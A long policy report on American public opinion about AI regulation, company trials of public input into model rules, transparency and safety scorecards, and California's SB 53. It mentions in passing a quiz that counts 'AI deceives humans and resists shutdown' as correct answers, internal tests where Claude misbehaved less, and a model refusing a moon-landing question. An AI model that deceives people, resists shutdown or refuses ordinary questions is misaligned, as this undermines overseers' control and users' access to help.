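| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 63%, against no regulation | 21%, against mandatory standards |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban on local data centers | 57%, against data centers without AI rules | 38%, against data centers with AI rules |
| RealClearPolling | New data center nearby | 37%, with no cost mentioned | 12%, if energy bills rose $50 a month |
| Rethink Priorities | Pause on AI research | 58–61%, in YouGov's polls | 51%, in more neutral wording |

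The preference for some regulation over none holds despite all this. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes an earlier AI Policy Institute poll in which 73% chose safety requirements and 7% chose no regulation, close to the 78% and 8% in June 2026. The safety option in the earlier poll even required companies to get a government board's approval before deployment.

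### Whether people keep their opinions

The Annenberg panel answered the same questions in spring and summer, which shows how consistent people's answers are when the wording doesn't change. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.66 for how often people used AI, 0.64 for its expected impact on the country and 0.55 for views on new data centers in their area, compared with 0.56 for how much they had heard about AI.

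To see what these numbers mean, suppose that each answer combines a lasting opinion with a passing influence, such as a hasty reading of the question. If the passing influences are unrelated between waves and equally large in both, then:

correlation = variance of lasting opinions ÷ (variance of lasting opinions + variance of passing influences)

On this model, a correlation of 0.55 means that lasting opinions account for 55% of the variation in people's answers about data centers, and passing influences account for the other 45%. Someone whose opposition was far above average in spring would typically be only about half as far above average by summer.

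Some people really did change their minds between the waves. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain. But people's expectations about AI's impact were almost as steady as their reports of how often they had used it in the past month. Those reports are a useful comparison because they concern behavior, and they show that the expectations were more than guesswork.

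Annenberg gives no correlation for its question on regulation, so the steady total there may also hide many changes of mind.

### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg, two political scientists at Swedish universities, ran an experiment to find out which features of AI regulation people prefer. Respondents in seven countries first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. Average agreement was 5.28, and ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

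Each person then compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random, so comparing how often people chose proposals with different features shows the effect of each feature. Political scientists call this a conjoint experiment.

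Safety mattered most to people, who chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. They preferred government over firms, and international over national rules, by only about 3 points each.

According to the supplement, respondents chose the first proposal listed 56% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal about as much as the 12 points it gained from aiming at safety. This doesn't bias the results, since each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many people did not feel strongly about their choices. The preference for government was close to zero in the first group of questions and 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third.

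Preferences differed meaningfully between countries. Americans favored safety and government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules, so the Future of Life Institute's result for international scientific organizations seems to be weaker evidence of a demand for international control. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. In China, the preference for safety was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

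### Would better-informed people want something else?

A critic might object that opinions this poorly informed should not guide policy. Most Americans misunderstand how a chatbot produces its answers, and people tend to invent a view when a question has no "don't know" option. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a particular model's safety, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The public seems to partly agree with the objection. On average, respondents to the survey by Eom and colleagues wanted 57% of the debate on AI policy to focus on science and 42% on the public's values.

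Whether or not people need to understand AI to deserve a say in it, those who scored high on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can do wanted more caution than those who scored low. Among high scorers, 79% said the possibility of human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Similarly, 71% of high scorers and 45% of low scorers said developers should either never build expert-level AI or wait until they could show it was safe. Low scorers were the only group whose first choice to make decisions about advanced AI was the companies building it.

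This doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worry. Worried people could instead be reading more about AI and so learning what it can do. High scorers were also older and better educated, and either difference might affect their views. The test also favors worried people, since anyone who suspects the worst of AI will say that it deceives humans and resists shutdown, and both answers count as correct.

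High scorers were also more enthusiastic about some of the benefits. Among them, 91% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. Some low scorers may simply have been less interested in the subject and less willing to take a side.

Other measures of familiarity show the opposite pattern. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 46% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who worked in AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, but those who already like it are also more likely to use it.

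The closest thing to a test of informed opinion is a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which specializes in briefing people before asking for their views. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how respondents read arguments for and against each proposal, using material that experts from both sides had checked. The survey covered AI that makes decisions about people's lives, in areas such as hiring and health care, so it did not directly concern the frontier labs.

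Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against government testing and audits convincing, but between 77% and 84% found those in favor convincing. After hearing both sides, 79% supported requiring a government test before companies could put such programs into use, and 78% supported audits afterwards. On disclosure, 74% would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained the programs.

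But the Program for Public Consultation briefed everyone, so it could not tell how much the briefing changed people's views. None of the polls described here ran the test that would show this, which is to brief a randomly chosen half of the respondents and then ask everyone the same questions. If the briefed half wanted less regulation, the critic would have a strong case against relying on ordinary polls, but if both halves gave much the same answers, ignorance would matter less than the critic supposes.

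## Trials in which companies asked the public to help set rules

Since 2022, several AI companies have asked members of the public to help write or revise rules for their products, which goes further than polling them on rules that someone else has written. The trials test whether people without technical training can do this work well, and how much of their advice a company will take.

### How Anthropic turned votes into training rules

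In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using a written list of principles (the "constitution") to guide part of a model's training.

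A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers left out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample was therefore probably better informed than the public. The researchers told participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and that they wanted the chatbot to behave in line with the public's values. Participants then used an online tool called Polis to vote on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on.

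Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing any that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant. This step already limited what the public could decide. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers gave each statement a score:

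score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

If 95% of group A and 40% of group B liked a statement, about three-quarters of all participants would be in favor, because group A had nearly twice as many members, but the statement would score only 0.38. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the trial but calls it a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because either group could block a statement that the other liked, though a minority scattered across both groups could not.

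Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. To make the two constitutions comparable, the researchers took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. Participants had no say in this cutoff. The lowest score included was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have narrowly missed, with a score of 0.72.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model then wrote pairs of replies to the same prompt, an AI judge picked the reply that better fitted a principle, and the researchers used those choices to train the model. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's constitution, so that any difference between the two would come from the principles.

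About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior. The models performed almost equally well:

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
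| Grade-school math | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by human raters | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by human raters | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, which come from chess and predict how often one side will beat the other. A lead of 22 points means raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time. The gap is small either way, but there is some doubt about which model did better because Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table.

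The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, age and race. It also discussed some controversial questions more readily. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer. However, its answers to political questions were slightly less like those of Americans than the standard model's were, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People may prefer a chatbot that doesn't take political sides.

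The trial showed that members of the public could write principles good enough to train a working model. It did not measure how closely the model followed each principle, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out. It also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and it could not show whether people's views changed, since they voted on the statements without discussing them together.

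Anthropic made limited use of the results. Its 2024 model card for Claude 3 credits the trial with one new principle, on respect for disability rights. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the current constitution as Anthropic's own vision for Claude and says that its content directly shapes the model's behavior. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore criticizes Anthropic for having a small internal team write the constitution, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

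Anthropic has since consulted more widely, through interviews and talks. It interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI, according to its *Societal Impacts* page. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution. One session led Anthropic to give Claude a tool for reminding itself of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved less in several internal tests. But the people in these talks were invited experts, and they had no vote on the constitution's text.

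### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design ways for the public to help set rules. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow, within the limits of the law. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied.

The grants produced methods more than rules. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* reports that teams found opinions could shift from day to day, much as individual answers did in Annenberg's panel, and that people with poor internet access were hard to reach. According to the news site Rappler, one team found 85% support for a clause calling for regular updates to AI policy. Its participants also became more likely to believe that the public could help guide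 AI, one of the few changes of view that any of the OpenAI projects measured.

OpenAI then set up a "collective alignment" team to build on the grants. The team's main result concerns the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what a model should do, ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained the ranking.

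OpenAI compared these preferences with its rules by having one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of replies, chance alone would produce 50%, so the agreement was above chance but weaker than it sounds. The model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

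Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. In one case a researcher saw that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants had not considered, such as mass political manipulation. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to the rules highest in its hierarchy, which customers cannot override.

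Some of this filtering was reasonable. For example, participants who preferred a more permissive reply about erotica had not been asked to think about children's safety. But OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so nobody outside the company checked whether the proposals matched what people had meant. OpenAI acknowledges this, and adds that such an automated process may not offer enough legitimacy. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

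### Forums run with Stanford

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a method called Deliberative Polling. Organizers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, arrange small-group discussions and then survey them again. The lab has run these forums with Meta and, more recently, with several companies at once.

| Forum | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
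| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality |
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 people | How chatbots should give advice and interact with people |
| Meta, October 2024 | More than 1,000 people | How AI agents should personalize their help and interact with users |
| Several companies, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents, and where agents are most valuable |

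AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as participants in the 2025 forum. It does not list OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

In Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, the Stanford organizers report that participants in the 2023 and 2024 forums repeatedly accepted various uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed. This is a demand for transparency, but only about the product. It is harder to trace what the companies did with the advice. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes participants as giving "considered feedback", which leaves each company free to ignore it. Landemore credits Meta with proving that large-scale deliberation works, but she wants a permanent institution instead of one-off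 pilots.

### Assemblies outside the companies

Universities and public bodies have organized citizens' assemblies on AI, in which a smaller group usually meets for longer and writes its own recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers a November 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 citizens agreed on 20 proposals, and a survey of 734 residents. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, a Scottish assembly that reported in June 2026 called for companies building new commercial data centers to set up trusts to benefit the local community. It also called for the law to require a public benefit before any private firm gets access to Scottish health service data. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists similar American efforts in Utah, California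 and Snohomish County.

These assemblies are free of company control, so they can raise subjects a company might prefer to avoid. But a lab has even less reason to follow their advice than to follow advice it asked for. They have influence mainly through governments, which can turn a recommendation on data centers into law.

### What participants could not decide

The company trials let participants influence how a product behaves, but none asked them what size of model to train, how fast to develop the next one, whether to release it or how staff could use it internally. Collective Constitutional AI came closest, because the public's words went directly into training, but participants were choosing a chatbot's manners and values after Anthropic had decided to build one. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) describes three uses for democratic processes: AI regulation,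 the governance of companies, and alignment, or shaping how a model behaves. The labs have experimented almost entirely with alignment.

Meanwhile, company leaders have discussed the speed of development among themselves and with the government. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Later that month the heads of the frontier companies signed a voluntary self-regulation agreement at the White House. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that the agreement did not come from a public vote or a transparent process.

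In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) call for a global citizens' assembly, independent of labs and governments, to take up this question. They argue that each lab and country might accept a slower pace if it could trust its rivals to do the same, and that inspectors hired by the labs cannot provide that trust alone. An assembly might be more credible to all sides. It would still need inspectors to check whether the labs kept their word, and the proposal would not change governments' incentives to race.

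### Legitimacy without power

Critics charge that these exercises make companies look democratic while changing very little. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the company decides which questions to ask, which options to offer and whether the resulting recommendations are feasible. It can keep the most contentious subjects off the agenda, on purpose or not, and a consensus on what remains may hide more important disagreements. They want people to be able to challenge a company's decisions from outside as well, by organizing, taking legal action and getting information from independent sources. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* calls such exercises "participation-washing".

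The organizers reply partly that the trials work. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run Meta's forums, says they proved feasible, allowed informed discussion and produced recommendations a company could act on. Huang and colleagues argue that a fair procedure can make people more willing to accept rules they dislike, and published their data so that others could check how they had turned votes into principles. The Stanford organizers concede part of the criticism, writing that "voluntary experiments aren't enough".

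The reply addresses doubts about whether the public is capable of this work, but Cohen and Suzor's objection is about who has the final say. The evidence supports them on that point. OpenAI did change its rules in response to the public, so the exercise was not just for show, but it made only the changes its own staff approved. None of these trials includes a case in which a company followed public advice that it had good commercial reasons to reject, which would be a better test.

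### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents whether scientists at Harvard and MIT should be allowed to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA at all. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease.

After crowded public hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, those requiring the two highest of four levels of laboratory containment. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time that the council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards and advise it. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, so the work could not go ahead while the board deliberated.

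The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) rejected calls for a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected it to set members against each other. Science for the People reported nine appointees and a later account in Cambridge Day reports seven, but both say that none was a research biologist. The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development.

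The board's members met twice a week for four months and heard scientists argue both sides, as a jury would. Cambridge Day reports that supporters of the research had the more polished case and that the existing data favored them. In December the board unanimously recommended allowing experiments at the second-highest containment level, under federal guidelines and some extra restrictions of its own. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board's work to The Harvard Crimson.

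The board could only advise, but the Cambridge City Council wrote its advice into law in February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the council adopted all eight of the board's recommendations and rejected a ban proposed by the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who then joined a unanimous vote for the ordinance. The ordinance required laboratories to train their staff in safety and to write a manual of procedures, which a new city Biohazards Committee would review.

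The board had more influence than participants in any of the AI trials because an elected council was ready to act on its answer and had the legal power to stop the work. Cambridge also had an advantage that few governments have over AI labs, because the laboratories belonged to local universities that could not easily leave, while an AI company can train its models almost anywhere. After hearing months of evidence, the board allowed the research but asked for stricter precautions than the federal government required, which counts against the fear that laypeople will ban whatever frightens them.

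Cambridge extended its recombinant DNA rules to private companies in 1981. Councilor Sandra Graham argued for tough enforcement because "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for the Biohazards Committee, since renamed the Cambridge Biosafety Committee.

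## Scorecards of what companies choose to disclose

AI companies choose most of what the public can read about them, and researchers have built scorecards to measure how much each company publishes. A Stanford-led team started the best known one, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The Future of Life Institute publishes another scorecard, the AI Safety Index, which grades how well companies manage risk.

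### How the Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what went into a model (34), the model itself and its release (30), and how people use it afterwards (36). For example, a company earns points for disclosing what the model cost to build, naming the outside bodies that evaluated it before release, and publishing how far the training data overlaps with the test questions. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, earned the point for cost, and no company earned the one for overlap.

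The researchers asked 23 companies to write a report on their flagship model, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed in 89% of cases, and settled the rest by discussion.

Each company then saw its provisional scores and had a week to give a first response. On average, companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators, and scores rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that also sells to businesses, gained 19 points.

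A score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Some of that gap is real, because the companies that wrote reports also did better on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use, scoring 4.6 points against 3.5. But the gap there is much smaller, so the index probably makes companies that declined to take part look more secretive than they are.

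### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a general retreat from transparency. But the researchers had assessed a different set of companies, using different indicators, than in 2024, and the published scores show how much the change of companies affected the results.

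| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The seven of those nine that wrote their own report both times | 56 | 54 |

The nine companies that stayed in the index lost only about 6 points on average. The other 11 points of the fall came from changes in which companies were scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left had averaged about 63 in 2024.

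The French lab Mistral accounts for about 4 of the 6 points. Its score dropped from 55 to 18 after it stopped writing its own report and replaced a flagship model that anyone could download with a closed one.

The new indicators probably explain some of the rest, but nobody can say exactly how much. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 from scratch, often setting a higher standard. Some companies also withdrew information. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed this in 2025.

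The averages also hide large gains and losses by individual companies. All four large labs did worse, with Meta losing 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The average for the seven companies that kept writing reports held nearly steady only because IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition, though a journal published the 2025 paper in 2026 without new scores.

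### What a point is worth

A point means that a company said something, but the statement may be false or of little use. For example, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers also can't tell how often a model had already seen the answers.

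The standards for a point can be low. In earlier editions, a company could earn one by describing its model as capable of "text generation". The researchers now require a list of the abilities that the developer specifically trained for. But a company that says it doesn't have a figure, such as the energy used in training, can still earn a point by naming the supplier that does. Every indicator also counts equally, so a figure for water use earns as many points as the results of a risk test.

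A company's ranking can depend heavily on what a scorecard counts. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI models to rate how completely developers' public documents covered a set of topics. xAI scored about 80%, among the highest in the study, but tied for last in the Transparency Index. This may be partly because the two studies covered different versions of xAI's Grok, but it is also easier to write a document with the expected sections than to reveal what a model cost or who uses it.

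### Grading safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge the quality of what companies do. Its latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence from public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

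No company did better than a C+. The worst area was "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that area.

The institute's campaign for limits on advanced AI affects what it measures. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A lab could be very open about its work and still score badly on both.

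The table compares the eight companies that appear in both indexes. Safety Index scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The December 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google (DeepMind) | 41 | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
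| OpenAI | 35 | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Meta | 31 | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| Mistral | 18 | not graded | 0.33 (F) |
| xAI | 14 | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |

Both indexes put Anthropic first among these companies and agree on the top three. DeepSeek shows most clearly that openness and safety are different. It beat Meta on transparency because it disclosed a good deal about its model and the computing power behind it, and let anyone download the model. But it scored zero on monitoring after release, and it got a failing grade on the Safety Index partly because it had published no safety framework.

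OpenAI and Google swap places for a similar reason. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its training data or computing power, which lowered its transparency score, but the safety experts thought its risk testing was the best of the nine.

In December 2025 xAI was joint last on transparency and fourth on the Safety Index. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because less than 0.2 points separated fourth place from eighth on the Safety Index. Small differences can also change a grade, as when OpenAI went from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points.

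Even the Safety Index depends heavily on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't independently verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its good ones. Other evidence sometimes helps, and although Meta has a reasonable written policy on whistleblowers, the institute marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stops a person from criticizing the company. In most cases, though, checking a claim requires an inspector with access to the company.

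### Late and missing system cards

It should be easier to check whether a company published a system card and whether it did so on time, but nobody seems to keep a current public record of late cards. The closest thing is *Canonical Provider Documentation*, in which the software vendor Ask Sage lists the cards for the models it can supply and marks the models whose developers never released a formal card.

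Independent trackers have struggled to keep up. When the Safety Index came out in July 2026, two websites by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that examined the labs' safety work and claims, AI Lab Watch and AISafetyClaims, had not been updated since September 2025. The nonprofit SaferAI revised its ratings that month, but it rates safety frameworks.

Most of what outsiders know about late or missing documents therefore comes from individual cases. Stanford HAI reports that Google was so late with its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4.

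System cards are even rarer for AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents in a research team's index had their own. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and planning.

### Why voluntary disclosure stalls

Economic theory gives a reason to expect much more openness than this. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the standard argument in 1981. Suppose that firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each firm can prove its own quality for free, and that buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, the average. Any firm above 50 would therefore gain by revealing its quality.

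Buyers would then realize that the silent firms were all below 50 and would offer them only 25. That gives firms above 25 a reason to disclose, which lowers the offer again, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this process unraveling, and it happens because buyers treat silence as bad news.

Now suppose that disclosure costs a firm 10. Let *t* be the quality at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Silent firms then range from 0 to *t*, so buyers pay them *t*/2. A firm at the threshold gets *t* − 10 if it discloses, which gives:

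*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20

Firms of quality below 20 don't disclose, and they receive 10. A firm of quality 19 would keep only 9 after paying 10 to disclose, so it does better by not disclosing. The threshold is always twice the cost of disclosure. At a cost of 30, no firm below 60 would disclose, and at a cost of 50 or more, no firm would.

The result also depends on buyers. Some may not understand the disclosures and will pay 50 to every firm, whatever it says. Others may understand them but assume that a silent firm is average, so they pay it 50 too. Either group makes silence more attractive:

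| Cost of disclosure | Buyers | Firms that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All understand disclosures and distrust silence | Only the very worst |
| 10 | All understand disclosures and distrust silence | Below 20 |
| 30 | All understand disclosures and distrust silence | Below 60 |
| 10 | Half cannot understand disclosures | Below 40 |
| 10 | Half assume that silent firms are average | Below about 47 |

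For AI labs, the main risks of disclosure are helping rivals and inviting lawsuits. Google told the index team that figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets and make its models easier to copy. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Disclosing training data also carries a legal risk, since authors and publishers have sued several developers over it, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

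Companies' disclosures fit this account. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, which help to sell a product, but only four published results from risk tests when the model came out. Wan and colleagues point out that risk results could expose a company to legal claims.

They also argue that secrecy is largely a choice, because IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The comparison is weaker evidence about the frontier labs, because IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build and the labs training the largest models probably have more to lose by revealing their methods.

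Businesses seem better able than consumers to understand the disclosures. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 on the Transparency Index, compared with 30 for those that serve both markets and 22.5 for the two that focus on consumers. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about training data and testing. Most people don't know how a chatbot produces its answers and would struggle to use such details.

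Even experts have trouble comparing the documents. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation for five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Such inconsistency can make it hard to find the same information in two documents, so a reader may not notice when one company has left it out.

There is little sign that buyers avoid companies that disclose less. OpenAI lost 14 points on the index in a period when it became the world's most valuable private company. This doesn't settle the question, since customers may dislike the secrecy but want the best model. A lab that won't describe its training data could be hiding something embarrassing or protecting a good idea, and buyers who can't tell which have less reason to assume the worst.

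People may still want disclosure even if they don't choose products based on it. Verasight's respondents overwhelmingly supported making companies publish safety tests, but they didn't have to give up a better chatbot to get them. Scorecards can put some pressure on companies by making it easier to see what they don't disclose. Wan and colleagues suggest that this pressure is weak, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, as if they wanted to avoid the bottom of the ranking but saw little benefit in reaching the top. Wan and colleagues don't expect the market to improve disclosure on many of the subjects companies are most secretive about, and they think the European Union's legal requirement to publish a summary of training data will do more.

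## Laws that require disclosure, and their first year

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI labs to publish some of the information they used to publish voluntarily. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws modeled on it, and the European Union has its own rules.

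SB 53 is a milder version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required labs to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have put duties on the companies that supply their computing power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules, finds that the strictest American bills have failed and that the ones that passed mostly follow what the industry was already doing. Under SB 53, a lab decides for itself what counts as safe enough, but it must write its procedures down, follow them and tell people about them.

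### Who California's law covers

The full text of the law is in AGORA's public database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

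These thresholds largely answer the complaint that safety laws burden start-ups. A start-up that adapts someone else's model isn't covered, because the law counts only the computing power the developer itself used. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model has to publish a short report of basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It can't be fined under the law for breaking these rules, because the fines apply only to large developers.

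A better objection is that the thresholds will miss some dangerous models. Training methods are improving, so a company may soon be able to build a dangerous model with less computing power. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's preamble, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027.

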